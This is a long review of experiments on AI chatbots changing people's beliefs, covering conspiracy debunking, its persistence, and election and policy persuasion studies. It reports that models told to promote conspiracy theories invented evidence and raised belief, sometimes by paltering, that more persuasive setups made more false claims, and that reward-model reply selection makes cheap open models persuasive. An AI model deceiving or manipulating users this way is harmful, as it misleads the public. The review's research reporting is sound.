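| Rabb and colleagues, antisemitic theories | 13.1 | 35–44 days | 896 of 1,224 | Same theory and attitudes to Jews |
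| Costello, Rabb and colleagues, Trump | 7.0 | About 2 months | 270 of 462 | A second attempt on Trump's life |
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues, Kirk | 7.5 | About 1 month | 872 of 1,042 | A church shooting and other popular theories |

Rabb and colleagues recruited people who believed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories, such as the theory that Jewish families manipulate world events. The participants' reasons varied widely. Of the claims they made in support of the theory that Jews are plotting to change the make-up of the US population, 60 per cent were each made by only one person. This is consistent with the idea that a standard rebuttal would miss most of what believers find convincing.

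The treated group discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the control group discussed working from home. A third group also discussed working from home, then read a message saying that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The message made the researchers' aim obvious without offering any counterargument, so it should have lowered reported belief among participants who wanted to please the researchers. Belief in this group fell by about 4 points more than in the control group, compared with 13.1 points after the debunking conversation. A wish to please the researchers can therefore explain only a small part of the change.

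How much of the fall in belief lasted depends on the calculation. The treated group's average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 during the session and was 70.3 about five weeks later. By this measure, 80 per cent of the fall remained. But in their main analysis, Rabb and colleagues estimated 49 per cent (45 to 53), based on how well each person's change during the session predicted that person's change five weeks later. In this analysis, a coefficient of 1 would mean that all of the change had lasted, and 0 that none had.

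They attribute the difference largely to the control group, whose belief declined over the five weeks although nobody had argued with them. This is consistent with the numbers. If 49 per cent of the 13.1-point effect remained, the conversation still accounted for about 6.4 points of the treated participants' 12-point drop from where they had started. Regression to the mean would have to account for the other 5 or 6 points.

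The lower figure also has a weakness, because it counts changes from any source. Some ratings move by accident during the session, for example when someone misplaces the slider, and these changes pull the coefficient down because they don't persist. Rabb and colleagues also compared the groups directly at follow-up and found that the effect on belief was still significant, so some of it clearly lasted. Half is a cautious estimate of how much, and 80 per cent is almost certainly too high.

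The same problem applies to the original study. If the control group's belief falls toward the treated group's over two months while the treated group's stays level, the effect shrinks even though nobody has returned to the theory. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand counted dropouts as unchanged, an effect of 12.7 points remained, which suggests that the gap between the groups in Study 1 stayed wide. Still, the near-perfect persistence they reported now looks like the high end of what to expect.

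Attitudes changed less than beliefs. Across all participants, the debunking conversation had no clear effect on how favourably people viewed Jews (1.0 point, −0.6 to 2.5). Among the 266 who had started with an unfavourable view, ratings rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group, but five weeks later the difference was no longer significant. The method based on individual changes put persistence at 53 per cent, but the group was too small to tell from either result whether the attitude change lasted.

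### Theories only a few days old

Debunking an old theory is easier in one respect, because decades of rebuttals are in the model's training data. When Costello, Rabb and colleagues began their first experiment, three days after the shooting at Trump's rally, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro relied less on facts than models had in conversations about older theories, and more often urged people to wait for reliable information. Belief fell by 7.0 points relative to a control group that debated cats and dogs. After the Kirk assassination, when more was known, a newer Gemini model produced a similar effect of 7.5 points. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly insisted that nobody had murdered him. The researchers included these conversations in their main analysis, but excluding them made little difference to the immediate effects.

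A second comparison group read a list of 15 checked facts about the event instead of talking with the model. The conversation reduced belief by 5.6 points more than the list in the Trump experiment and by 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. But in the Trump experiment, 32 people left the debunking conversation early, compared with three in the control chat and none in the list group. Costello, Rabb and colleagues counted the beliefs of those who left as unchanged and also calculated Lee bounds, which give a range for the effect that allows for uneven dropout. The conversation still reduced belief more than the control chat, but after allowing for sampling error, the bounds were consistent with the conversation doing no better than the list.

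The researchers did not ask people in either follow-up whether they still believed the theory they had discussed, so neither experiment has a persistence ratio. Instead, they waited for another event that might attract conspiracy theories. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman was found hiding on his property. Participants from the original experiment then answered questions about who would ever learn the truth. Treated believers had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would know it (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.31 to 0.84).

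In an earlier version of the same paper, the researchers described treated participants as "half as likely" to believe conspiracies about the second event. Halving the odds of a belief usually reduces its likelihood by less than half. If 60 per cent of the control group held such a belief, an odds ratio of 0.52 would mean that about 44 per cent of the treated group held it. In the 2026 version, which adds the Kirk experiment, the researchers call the evidence for lasting effects on later beliefs only suggestive.

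The tone changed because of the results of the Kirk follow-up. About a month after the conversations, the researchers asked participants about a shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan. They found no detectable effect on belief in a conspiracy behind the attack, which was 0.5 points lower in the treated group (interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher). Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, which was barely significant. When the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to return, the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

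Costello, Rabb and colleagues point out that fewer people suspected a conspiracy behind the church attack, which left less belief to reduce. But the Kirk follow-up had three times as many participants as the Trump one, and the researchers registered its analysis in advance, so its null result should carry more weight than the halved odds. The small drop in belief in other popular theories is harder to dismiss, because it is about as large as the 2.5-point drop that remained after two months in the 2024 study.

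## 2025 and 2026: what produces the change, and whether it favours the truth

A chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory supplies facts, responds to the person's own reasons, sounds confident and stays patient throughout. The 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand could not show which of these lowered belief. If people change their minds mostly because the evidence is sound, chatbots will mainly move them towards the truth. But if people respond to anything that looks like sound evidence, a chatbot can move them towards whatever it is instructed to argue for.

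### Conversations with one ingredient missing

*Just the Facts* tested eight versions of the debunking conversation with GPT-4 on 1,297 people. In one version, researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, and in another they asked participants to debate it. In others, the model kept its answers concise or gave factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The conversation reduced belief in all of these versions. The only version with no detectable effect was the one in which researchers told the model to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

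This makes some other explanations less likely. Telling people that the model was trying to persuade them should have weakened the effect if it depended on their not noticing, and concise replies should have failed if long ones worked by wearing people down. But if participants were split evenly, each version had only about 160 people. That is enough to show that the conversation still works without a given element, but too few to rule out a modest drop in its effect.

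The model's reasoning-based tactics were also the only ones that statistically accounted for the change in belief, and participants who felt persuaded mostly credited its rational, evidence-focused approach. Both findings are weaker evidence, because the researchers did not randomly assign the tactics and people often misjudge what changed their minds.

Facts may also be more persuasive when they address a person's own reasons for a belief. That could be why conversations lowered belief more than a list of facts did in the experiments by Costello, Rabb and colleagues.

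Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, asked whether fitting the argument to a person's values also helps. Before the 2024 US election, they recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. In the information-tailored version, the model addressed each participant's specific fraud claim. In the values-tailored version, it also received a summary of the participant's values and was told to use them without revealing that it knew them. A third group talked with a model that called the claim false but was not allowed to give reasons or counterevidence.

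In the first experiment, belief that fraud had changed the result ended 3.7 points lower after the information-tailored conversation than after the bare denial, and 2.4 points lower after the values-tailored one. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy*, the gap between the two tailored versions was 1.3 points with a standard error of 1.3, which is not statistically significant. The information-tailored version could be better by almost 4 points or slightly worse. The experiment gives no sign that appealing to values adds anything, but it cannot show that the two versions work equally well.

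The second experiment, whose control group debated cats and dogs, only partly supports the idea that evidence produces the change. Compared with the pet debate, the information-tailored conversation lowered participants' confidence in their own fraud claim by 4.4 points, while the bare denial had no effect. The tailored conversation lowered the broader belief that fraud had changed the result by 3.6 points and the denial lowered it by 2.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the sample that Hopkins and colleagues had registered in advance, the denial lowered this broader belief slightly more than the tailored conversation did. Perhaps facts are needed to weaken belief in a particular claim, while a firm contradiction can slightly reduce a general suspicion. The comparison is also imperfect because the denials came from GPT-4o and the tailored conversations from GPT-4 Turbo.

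These effects are all much smaller than the 10.6-point drop in belief about election fraud in the 2024 study. The participants were all Republicans and another election was approaching, which may have made them harder to persuade.

### Whether the partner seems human

People might accept a correction from a machine because it seems neutral, or because admitting an error to it is less embarrassing. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* by telling some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an "expert". GPT-4o wrote all the replies, using a more human-sounding style for half of the 955 participants.

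Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference. The "expert" label was ambiguous, but when the researchers later asked for comments, 45 per cent of the people who had seen it gave answers that clearly described a human, and 21 per cent suspected an AI. More people dropped out in the expert condition (47.5 per cent, against 42.7), but the result held when the researchers counted everyone who dropped out as unchanged. Boissin told PsyPost that a human with the same knowledge could probably have had a similar effect, but that a person would find it extremely difficult to assemble so much information in real time (Dolan, 2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*).

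Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported ideas, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5. The 5-point drop was among people who had not named a conspiracy theory, so the difference could come from the people as well as the beliefs.

Two later studies found that the label does matter, but in opposite directions. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Some participants knew it was an AI, while the researchers told others it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Compared with the control group, belief fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and by 13.8 points with the human label. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening to their freedom to decide for themselves.

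Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they had talked with a human. If these people were harder to persuade, excluding them made the human label look more effective than it was. The excluded people had similar starting beliefs, ages and education to those who stayed, but this doesn't show that they were as easy to persuade.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports the opposite result. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with a language model that argued against their initial position. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who thought they were talking with another participant. In pilot studies, many people had said that an AI's position was fixed or that an AI could not really hold an opinion. Tomaino concludes that participants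 saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind, and so defended their own views less.

Other experiments give this explanation mixed support. Ballot and colleagues found no clear difference in how much people argued back under the two labels, and in *Just the Facts* the model still persuaded people who were asked to debate it. But DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that people who argued more changed their views less. Their 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before discussing that view with GPT-4.1, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning included a photo of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from the opposing party.

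Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, after the strongest warning. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, that warning reduced the share who completely reversed their view from 34 to 22 per cent. People who saw it also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned the warning but not the arguing, so they cannot show that arguing back made people's views change less.

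The experiments had conflicting results about which label helps, probably in part because their topics differ so much. Facts can settle much of a dispute about a vaccine, but not much of one about when to exercise. Still, in at least some of the experiments, people responded differently to a model with the same instructions depending on what they believed about it, so evidence is only part of the explanation.

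### Models that argue for the conspiracy theory

In most of these experiments, the model argued for the view that experts hold, so the results cannot show whether people follow the truth or the more fluent speaker. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these possibilities by having models argue on both sides. They published three experiments in January as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In July they added a fourth, bringing the total to 3,996 participants, and renamed the paper *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

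Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for believing and doubting it. They rated a one-sentence summary of the theory from 0 to 100, and only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75 took part. A computer then assigned each person to a model that argued either for the theory ("bunking") or against it. Participants typically sent four or five messages before rating the summary again. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant misleading someone.

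The study had no control group that talked about something else, but participants started near the middle of the scale, so regression to the mean should not have moved their average far in either direction. The comparison between the two sides also relies on random assignment.

Study 1 used a "jailbroken" version of GPT-4o, which the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to rarely refuse requests. Study 2 used the ordinary version with its safeguards. In both, the researchers explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. The model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the safeguards made no detectable difference. In Study 2, belief rose by about 12 points when the model argued for the theory.

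Debunking produced more of the very large changes, such as shifts of 40 points or more. On average, though, the model was not detectably more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

### What happens when the model has to be accurate

In Study 3, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it was debunking or promoting a belief. Debunking lowered belief by 11.0 points (95 per cent interval 8.7 to 13.3), about as much as before. Promotion raised belief by only 4.6 points (2.5 to 6.6), about a third of the earlier effect. The instruction therefore weakened debunking little or not at all, although experiments on political topics found that more persuasive models tended to be less accurate.

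The researchers had an AI system with web access score the model's factual claims to check whether the model had followed the instruction. Of the ordinary model's claims in favour of conspiracy theories, 22.8 per cent were false without the accuracy rule, compared with 5.9 per cent with it.

The rule made the model less effective at promoting the theory in two ways. In about 15 per cent of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64 per cent of the ordinary model's earlier effect, presumably because accurate arguments for a false conclusion tend to be weaker. The researchers did not preregister Study 3 separately and describe all its results as exploratory.

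Some of the effect remained because true statements can still mislead. Someone could truthfully point out that the US government has lied about secret medical experiments, then ask why anyone should trust it about the moon landings. Psychologists call this kind of deception "paltering". In Study 2, the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of conspiracy theories still raised belief by 11.5 points. Fact-checking each sentence would miss much of this deception, because it comes from which facts the model includes and leaves out.

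Study 4 tested four newer models with their makers' usual safeguards. The researchers again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table also includes results for GPT-4o under the accuracy rule.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief, in points (95% interval) | Conversations in which it did so | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | +23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) | 97% | 40.7% |
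| Grok 4 (xAI) | +20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o with the accuracy rule (Study 3) | +4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) | 85% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | −14.0 (−17.4 to −10.6) | 21% | 3.6% |

Claude, Grok and Gemini also lowered belief by 17 to 25 points when told to debunk, but their order was reversed. Gemini, which had raised belief least, lowered it most, and Claude lowered it least. Claude's proportion of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini, yet it raised belief at least as much. The models differ in many other ways, but these results show no sign that models with a higher proportion of false claims were more persuasive.

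When instructed to promote the conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 per cent. As a result, people assigned to hear a case for the theory came to believe it less. This shows that a capable model can resist such instructions without a special accuracy rule. The other three companies' safeguards did not have this effect.

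### Corrections, trust and public posts

To avoid leaving people misinformed, the researchers corrected everyone whose model had been told to promote a theory. These participants first read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In Study 2, this lowered belief in the theory by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation.

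In Study 4 the debunking group also had a second conversation of this kind, and the effect of debunking persisted. This makes it less likely that people simply reversed their answers whenever a second chatbot contradicted the first. But the correction had advantages that are rare in ordinary life. It came immediately, from a model with access to exactly what the participant had heard, and after a notice that made the researchers' view clear.

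Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did no follow-up after the rating that came after the correction, so there is no persistence ratio for beliefs that the model promoted. Even with a follow-up, the correction would have made the ratio impossible to calculate, because that would require leaving an uncorrected group misinformed for weeks. It is also unknown whether the correction lasted, or whether some of the false belief returned once people had forgotten the details.

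The results on trust are contradictory. The January version reported that participants rated the chatbot more positively, and that their trust in AI rose more, when it promoted conspiracy theories than when it debunked them. The July version repeats this in its summary and discussion. But its pooled analysis of all four studies, limited to conversations where the model followed its instructions, found ratings 0.23 standard deviations higher and trust 0.09 higher for debunking. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Study 4 may have reversed the earlier pattern, or one of the statements may be a mistake. Either way, misleading people did little damage to the chatbot's reputation with them.

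Study 4 also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Nobody posted anything. After debunking, the share of people who would publicly support the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22.2 points. Promotion had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the share who would post in support by between 8 and 9 points, though neither increase was quite statistically significant, and Gemini produced no clear change.

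This gap is surprising because the conversations had changed private belief by similar amounts in both directions. It was just as large among people whose belief had not moved in the model's direction. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. Participants may also have found it awkward to tell a researcher that they would spread a conspiracy theory. The researchers argue that a wish to please them would have affected the belief ratings just as much, but admitting to a suspicion is probably easier than saying you would spread it.

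### Whether true claims have an advantage

David Rand, who worked on both the 2024 study and the later experiments, explained the debunking results optimistically in a Wall Street Journal interview that To Vima republished. He said most conspiracy theories are highly implausible and people recognise a better explanation when they hear it. If he is right, most of the changes in these experiments are improvements, and overseers who change their minds after reading a model's evidence will usually have learned something.

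The experiments support part of this. Removing the evidence eliminated the effect in *Just the Facts*, and requiring accuracy weakened only the side that was usually wrong. Debunking also produced more of the largest changes in belief.

But people responded just as readily, on average, to evidence that a model had invented. They could not easily check a dozen factual claims during a conversation, and had no obvious reason to doubt most of them. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues pooled their four studies, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) also links greater trust in language models to larger changes of opinion, and found fallacious reasoning in about one in six conversational turns by both people and models. Trust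 in the source should have mattered less if participants were judging only the quality of the evidence in front of them.

The second explanation, that people respond to what looks like evidence, therefore fits the results better. True claims have an advantage when the model has to be accurate, because it can then offer less support for a false conclusion. They may also have an advantage later, when somebody supplies a correction or people think about what they would say in public. But in a single conversation with a model free to invent evidence, true claims had no advantage on average.

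This conclusion applies to people who were undecided. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues excluded anyone who rated their theory below 25, so they did not test whether a model could persuade someone who was confident that the moon landings were real. Such a person may know enough to notice invented evidence, or may at least have a reason to look for it. Rand's explanation could still hold for them, even though a short conversation lowered belief among confident believers in the 2024 study.

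## 2025: conversations about elections and policy

In many conversations about conspiracy theories, the chatbot could cite strong evidence against the theory, but facts rarely settle a political choice. Two people can agree on what a tax cut will cost and still disagree about whether it is worth it, and most voters already know a good deal about the candidates. Earlier field experiments on election campaigns also gave little reason to expect large effects. In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* each published a large study of whether a conversation with a language model persuades voters more effectively than those campaigns did.

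### Harris against Trump

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), recruited 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). A random half also named the policy issue that mattered most to them, and the rest named the personal quality that mattered most in a candidate. A computer then assigned each person to a model that argued for either Harris or Trump. The model received the person's preference and instructions to be respectful and fact-based. The conversation lasted three rounds, or about eight minutes.

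There was no active control group, so the main result is the gap between the two treated groups. People who had talked with the pro-Trump model ended 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked with the pro-Harris model (95 per cent interval 2.0 to 3.7). The models moved people in opposite directions, so the effect per model averaged about half that. Vargiu and Nai (2025), two of the study's referees, put the effect of a conversation at 2 to 3 points in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. That range fits the gap between the groups better than the average effect of one model.

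The average includes many people who could hardly move because they started at 0 or 100 and then heard a case for the candidate they already supported. The models had more effect on people who initially opposed the candidate the model argued for. The gap between the two models was also wider among people who leaned towards Trump. These people had little room to move further towards him, so the pro-Harris model probably produced most of the gap in this group. The regression results imply a gap of about 3.8 points when the conversation was about policy and 2.0 points when it was about personal qualities.

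Lin and colleagues also told each model to make its candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely. Supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by about 2.5 points, but opponents' did not fall. The conversations changed some attitudes to the candidates but not feelings towards the Democratic and Republican parties.

### Canada, Poland and a vote on psychedelic drugs

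When Lin and colleagues revised the paper, they added experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada, between Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, where the main candidates were Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. They had also run an experiment in Massachusetts shortly before the 2024 election, on a ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Strong supporters and strong opponents of the measure heard only the case against their own position, and the researchers compared each group with a control group. A computer assigned everyone else to hear one side or the other.

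| Vote | People in the comparison | Comparison | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | Pro-Trump model against pro-Harris model | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canada | 766 of 1,530 | Pro-Poilievre model against pro-Carney model | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Poland | 523 of 2,118 | Pro-Nawrocki model against pro-Trzaskowski model | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Massachusetts, strong opponents | 99 | Case for legalisation against control | +14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
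| Massachusetts, people in between | 193 | Case for against case against | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Massachusetts, strong supporters | 209 | Case against legalisation against control | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

The Canadian and Polish rows cover only people who talked to a model with the standard instructions. In both countries, each model moved people about 5 points towards its candidate, and the two shifts add up to the 10-point gap.

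The effects in Canada and Poland were more than three times as large as in the United States. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. This fits Kalla and Broockman's earlier finding that campaign persuasion works better on ballot measures than in general elections. But Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the countries also differ in other ways, including the number of parties and how polarised voters are.

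The Massachusetts experiment also gives some evidence on how far a change of attitude spreads to related issues. Among people without a strong initial view, those who heard arguments for the ballot measure and those who heard arguments against it differed by 22.7 points on the measure. They differed by 8.9 points on legalising drugs in general and by 2.6 points on cannabis, and the cannabis difference could be due to chance. The conversation therefore changed some closely related views, but not as widely as a change in values would require. Someone who had come to value personal freedom more would probably have changed their view on cannabis too, unless that view was already firm.

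In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues also tested a version of the model that was not allowed to use facts or evidence. The gap fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki model even moved Nawrocki's own supporters about 3 points towards his opponent. One referee found this version confusing, according to the *Peer Review File*. Its instructions also banned rationality, critical thinking and all reason-based persuasion, so the comparison shows only the combined effect of evidence and reasoning.

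### What was left after 41 days

Only the US election experiment had a follow-up. Of the 2,306 participants, 1,936 (84 per cent) rated the candidates again, on average 41 days after the conversation. Return rates did not differ detectably between the two groups.

The widely reported result that about a third of the effect remained comes from the method based on individual changes, which Rabb and colleagues also used for antisemitic conspiracy theories. The estimate was 34 per cent (23 to 44), or 25 per cent if everyone who dropped out had returned to their starting view.

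The more direct method is to compare the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups again at the follow-up. The effect was then 26 per cent of its original size, or less than one point on the 100-point scale. This is the best estimate of the persistence ratio, but it was not significantly different from zero, so the data are also compatible with no lasting effect.

Lin and colleagues argue that the direct comparison is too weak to detect a small effect that has partly faded. They simulated studies of different sizes, and the direct comparison detected a lasting effect in 41 per cent of the combinations they tried, while their own method detected one in 85 per cent. This is a good argument about sensitivity, but in the simulated data the conversation caused every change during the session. Real ratings also change by accident, or because people think harder about the question the second time. Their method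 shows that changes during the session tended to last, which is weaker evidence that the model's arguments caused the lasting part.

The estimate may also depend on Lin and colleagues' adjustment for people's starting ratings, though they write that the results are similar without it. Their supplement gives an unadjusted figure of 0.72 for candidate preference, more than twice the adjusted one. This is probably a copying error, because the same number and interval appear in the supplement as the result of a different analysis.

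At the follow-up, people who had talked with the pro-Harris model were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris (0.4 to 5.5), almost the same difference as on the day of the conversation. There was no such effect on voting for Trump. The Harris result deserves caution because the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance and only one of the two showed an effect.

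They also asked people what they remembered of the conversation. They found no detectable difference in persistence between people who recalled something and people who recalled nothing, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

### Nineteen models and 707 policy issues

In the much larger *Science* study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues investigated what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. There were 42,357 different participants, and the headline figure of 76,977 counts people once for each experiment they joined. Unlike the US election experiment, this study had control groups that heard no persuasive case.

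The table shows how much each change to the model or its instructions added to its effect on opinions. For comparison, conversations moved people's opinions by 9.4 points on average.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
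| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most, open models | 2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The first row confirms that conversation adds something to the text alone. A written message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points and one from GPT-4.5 by 6.9, so talking with the model was about half as effective again. (The authors' manuscript gives the gain for GPT-4o as 41 per cent, but 2.94 points is 48 per cent of 6.1.)

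Model size affects persuasion less than many people had feared. Size is often measured by the computing power used to train a model on huge amounts of text, before *post-training* shapes how it behaves in conversation. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues post-trained in the same way, larger ones were reliably more persuasive. Among commercial models, which developers post-train differently, size had no clear relationship with persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), which are both thought to be considerably larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them by only 8.6.

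The researchers also tried to train models to be more persuasive. In one method, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations, but this had no detectable effect. The other method used a *reward model*, a second model trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open models about a third more persuasive on average. With this method, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a group with little money could build a persuasive chatbot without the safeguards of a commercial one.

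Personalisation had a small effect, adding at most one point in any version the researchers tried. Some versions gave the model only the person's initial rating and reasons, while others used personal details such as age, education and party to train the model or choose its replies. In the Polish election experiment, removing personalisation made no detectable difference, but the experiment was far too small to detect an effect of half a point. In all these conversations the model could respond to what the person had just said, so the results do not show that a fixed script would work as well.

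### More claims, and less accurate ones

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Two approaches based on psychology, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than that simple instruction. In moral reframing, the model ties its argument to the listener's moral values. In deep canvassing, it first asks about the person's views and listens, much as the canvassers did in Miami. The researchers point out that people may find a machine that listens less convincing than a person who does, so this finding does not count against the Miami result.

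The researchers used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in each conversation and checked its work against that of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. The number of claims was not randomly assigned, so something else about those conversations, such as a more expert tone, could explain part of the relationship.

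Most of the claims were accurate. An AI system with web search rated 81 per cent of them as more true than false. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate:

- The instruction to use facts reduced the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70 to 56 per cent for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments.
- The newer GPT-4o, which was more persuasive than the older one, had about 13 percentage points fewer accurate claims.
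- The reward model lowered accuracy among open models by about 2 points.

Imitating successful conversations did the opposite, raising accuracy by about 5 points without making the models more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims make these models persuasive or are merely a by-product of making so many claims. When they told one large Llama model to use invented information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The false claims probably appear because a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of good ones.

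Lin and colleagues similarly found that, in all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, despite the instruction to be fact-based. They were not more persuasive. Some of the inaccurate claims were one-sided rather than invented. For example, the AI system that checked the claims marked down an argument for Trump's economic competence because the argument ignored growth that had begun under Barack Obama.

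These results differ from those of the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, in which an accuracy rule made a model much worse at promoting a theory. The difference is likely due to the subject. Nearly all the conspiracy theories were false, whereas a question such as whether to raise a tax has true and relevant facts on both sides, so a model can be persuasive without inventing any. A rule against false claims would therefore probably limit political persuasion less than it limited the promotion of conspiracy theories.

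The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, training and instructions. They used machine learning to pick out the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect, then measured their actual effect, which was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22.5 checkable claims on average, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent in all conversations.

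### A month after the policy conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again one month after their first experiment. Each person had had two conversations, the first about one of ten issues and the second about one from a much longer list. Among people who had talked with GPT-4o and answered both times, 36 per cent of the first conversation's immediate effect remained, and 42 per cent of the second's. Both figures were clearly different from zero. If the immediate effect was about 9 points, as it was for GPT-4o generally in that experiment, between 3 and 4 points remained.

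This is better evidence of a lasting change than the US election study, because the immediate effect was larger and left more to detect later. A similar share of the effect remained in both studies, well below the nearly complete persistence that Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported for conspiracy beliefs. Researchers could compare persistence over longer periods in later experiments, which tested language models against expert human persuaders.

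The follow-up included no models trained for persuasion, which appeared only in the second and third experiments, so nobody knows whether the extra points gained with the reward model last as long as the rest of the effect. The reward model learned only from opinions measured during or just after the conversation. If that led it to favour replies that impress people only briefly, the extra points might fade faster.

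### Paid volunteers, a "neutral" chatbot and no opposing campaign

The participants in both studies had signed up for paid surveys. One referee of the *Nature* paper argued that people who agree to chat with an AI may be more open to its arguments, while real voters are distracted or cynical. Lin and colleagues largely accepted this and added a passage saying that volunteers may show larger effects. The passage also says that it will be a major challenge for campaigns to get voters, especially the other side's supporters, who moved most, to talk with their chatbots.

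Hackenburg and colleagues defend their sample more firmly. Weighting it to match the British population by age, sex and education made no real difference. Earlier research also found that treatments with larger effects on online volunteers tend to have larger effects on representative samples. That finding supports their comparisons between models and instructions more than their estimates of the effects' absolute size. They also note that participants could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average. But they doubt many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political argument with a chatbot in ordinary life.

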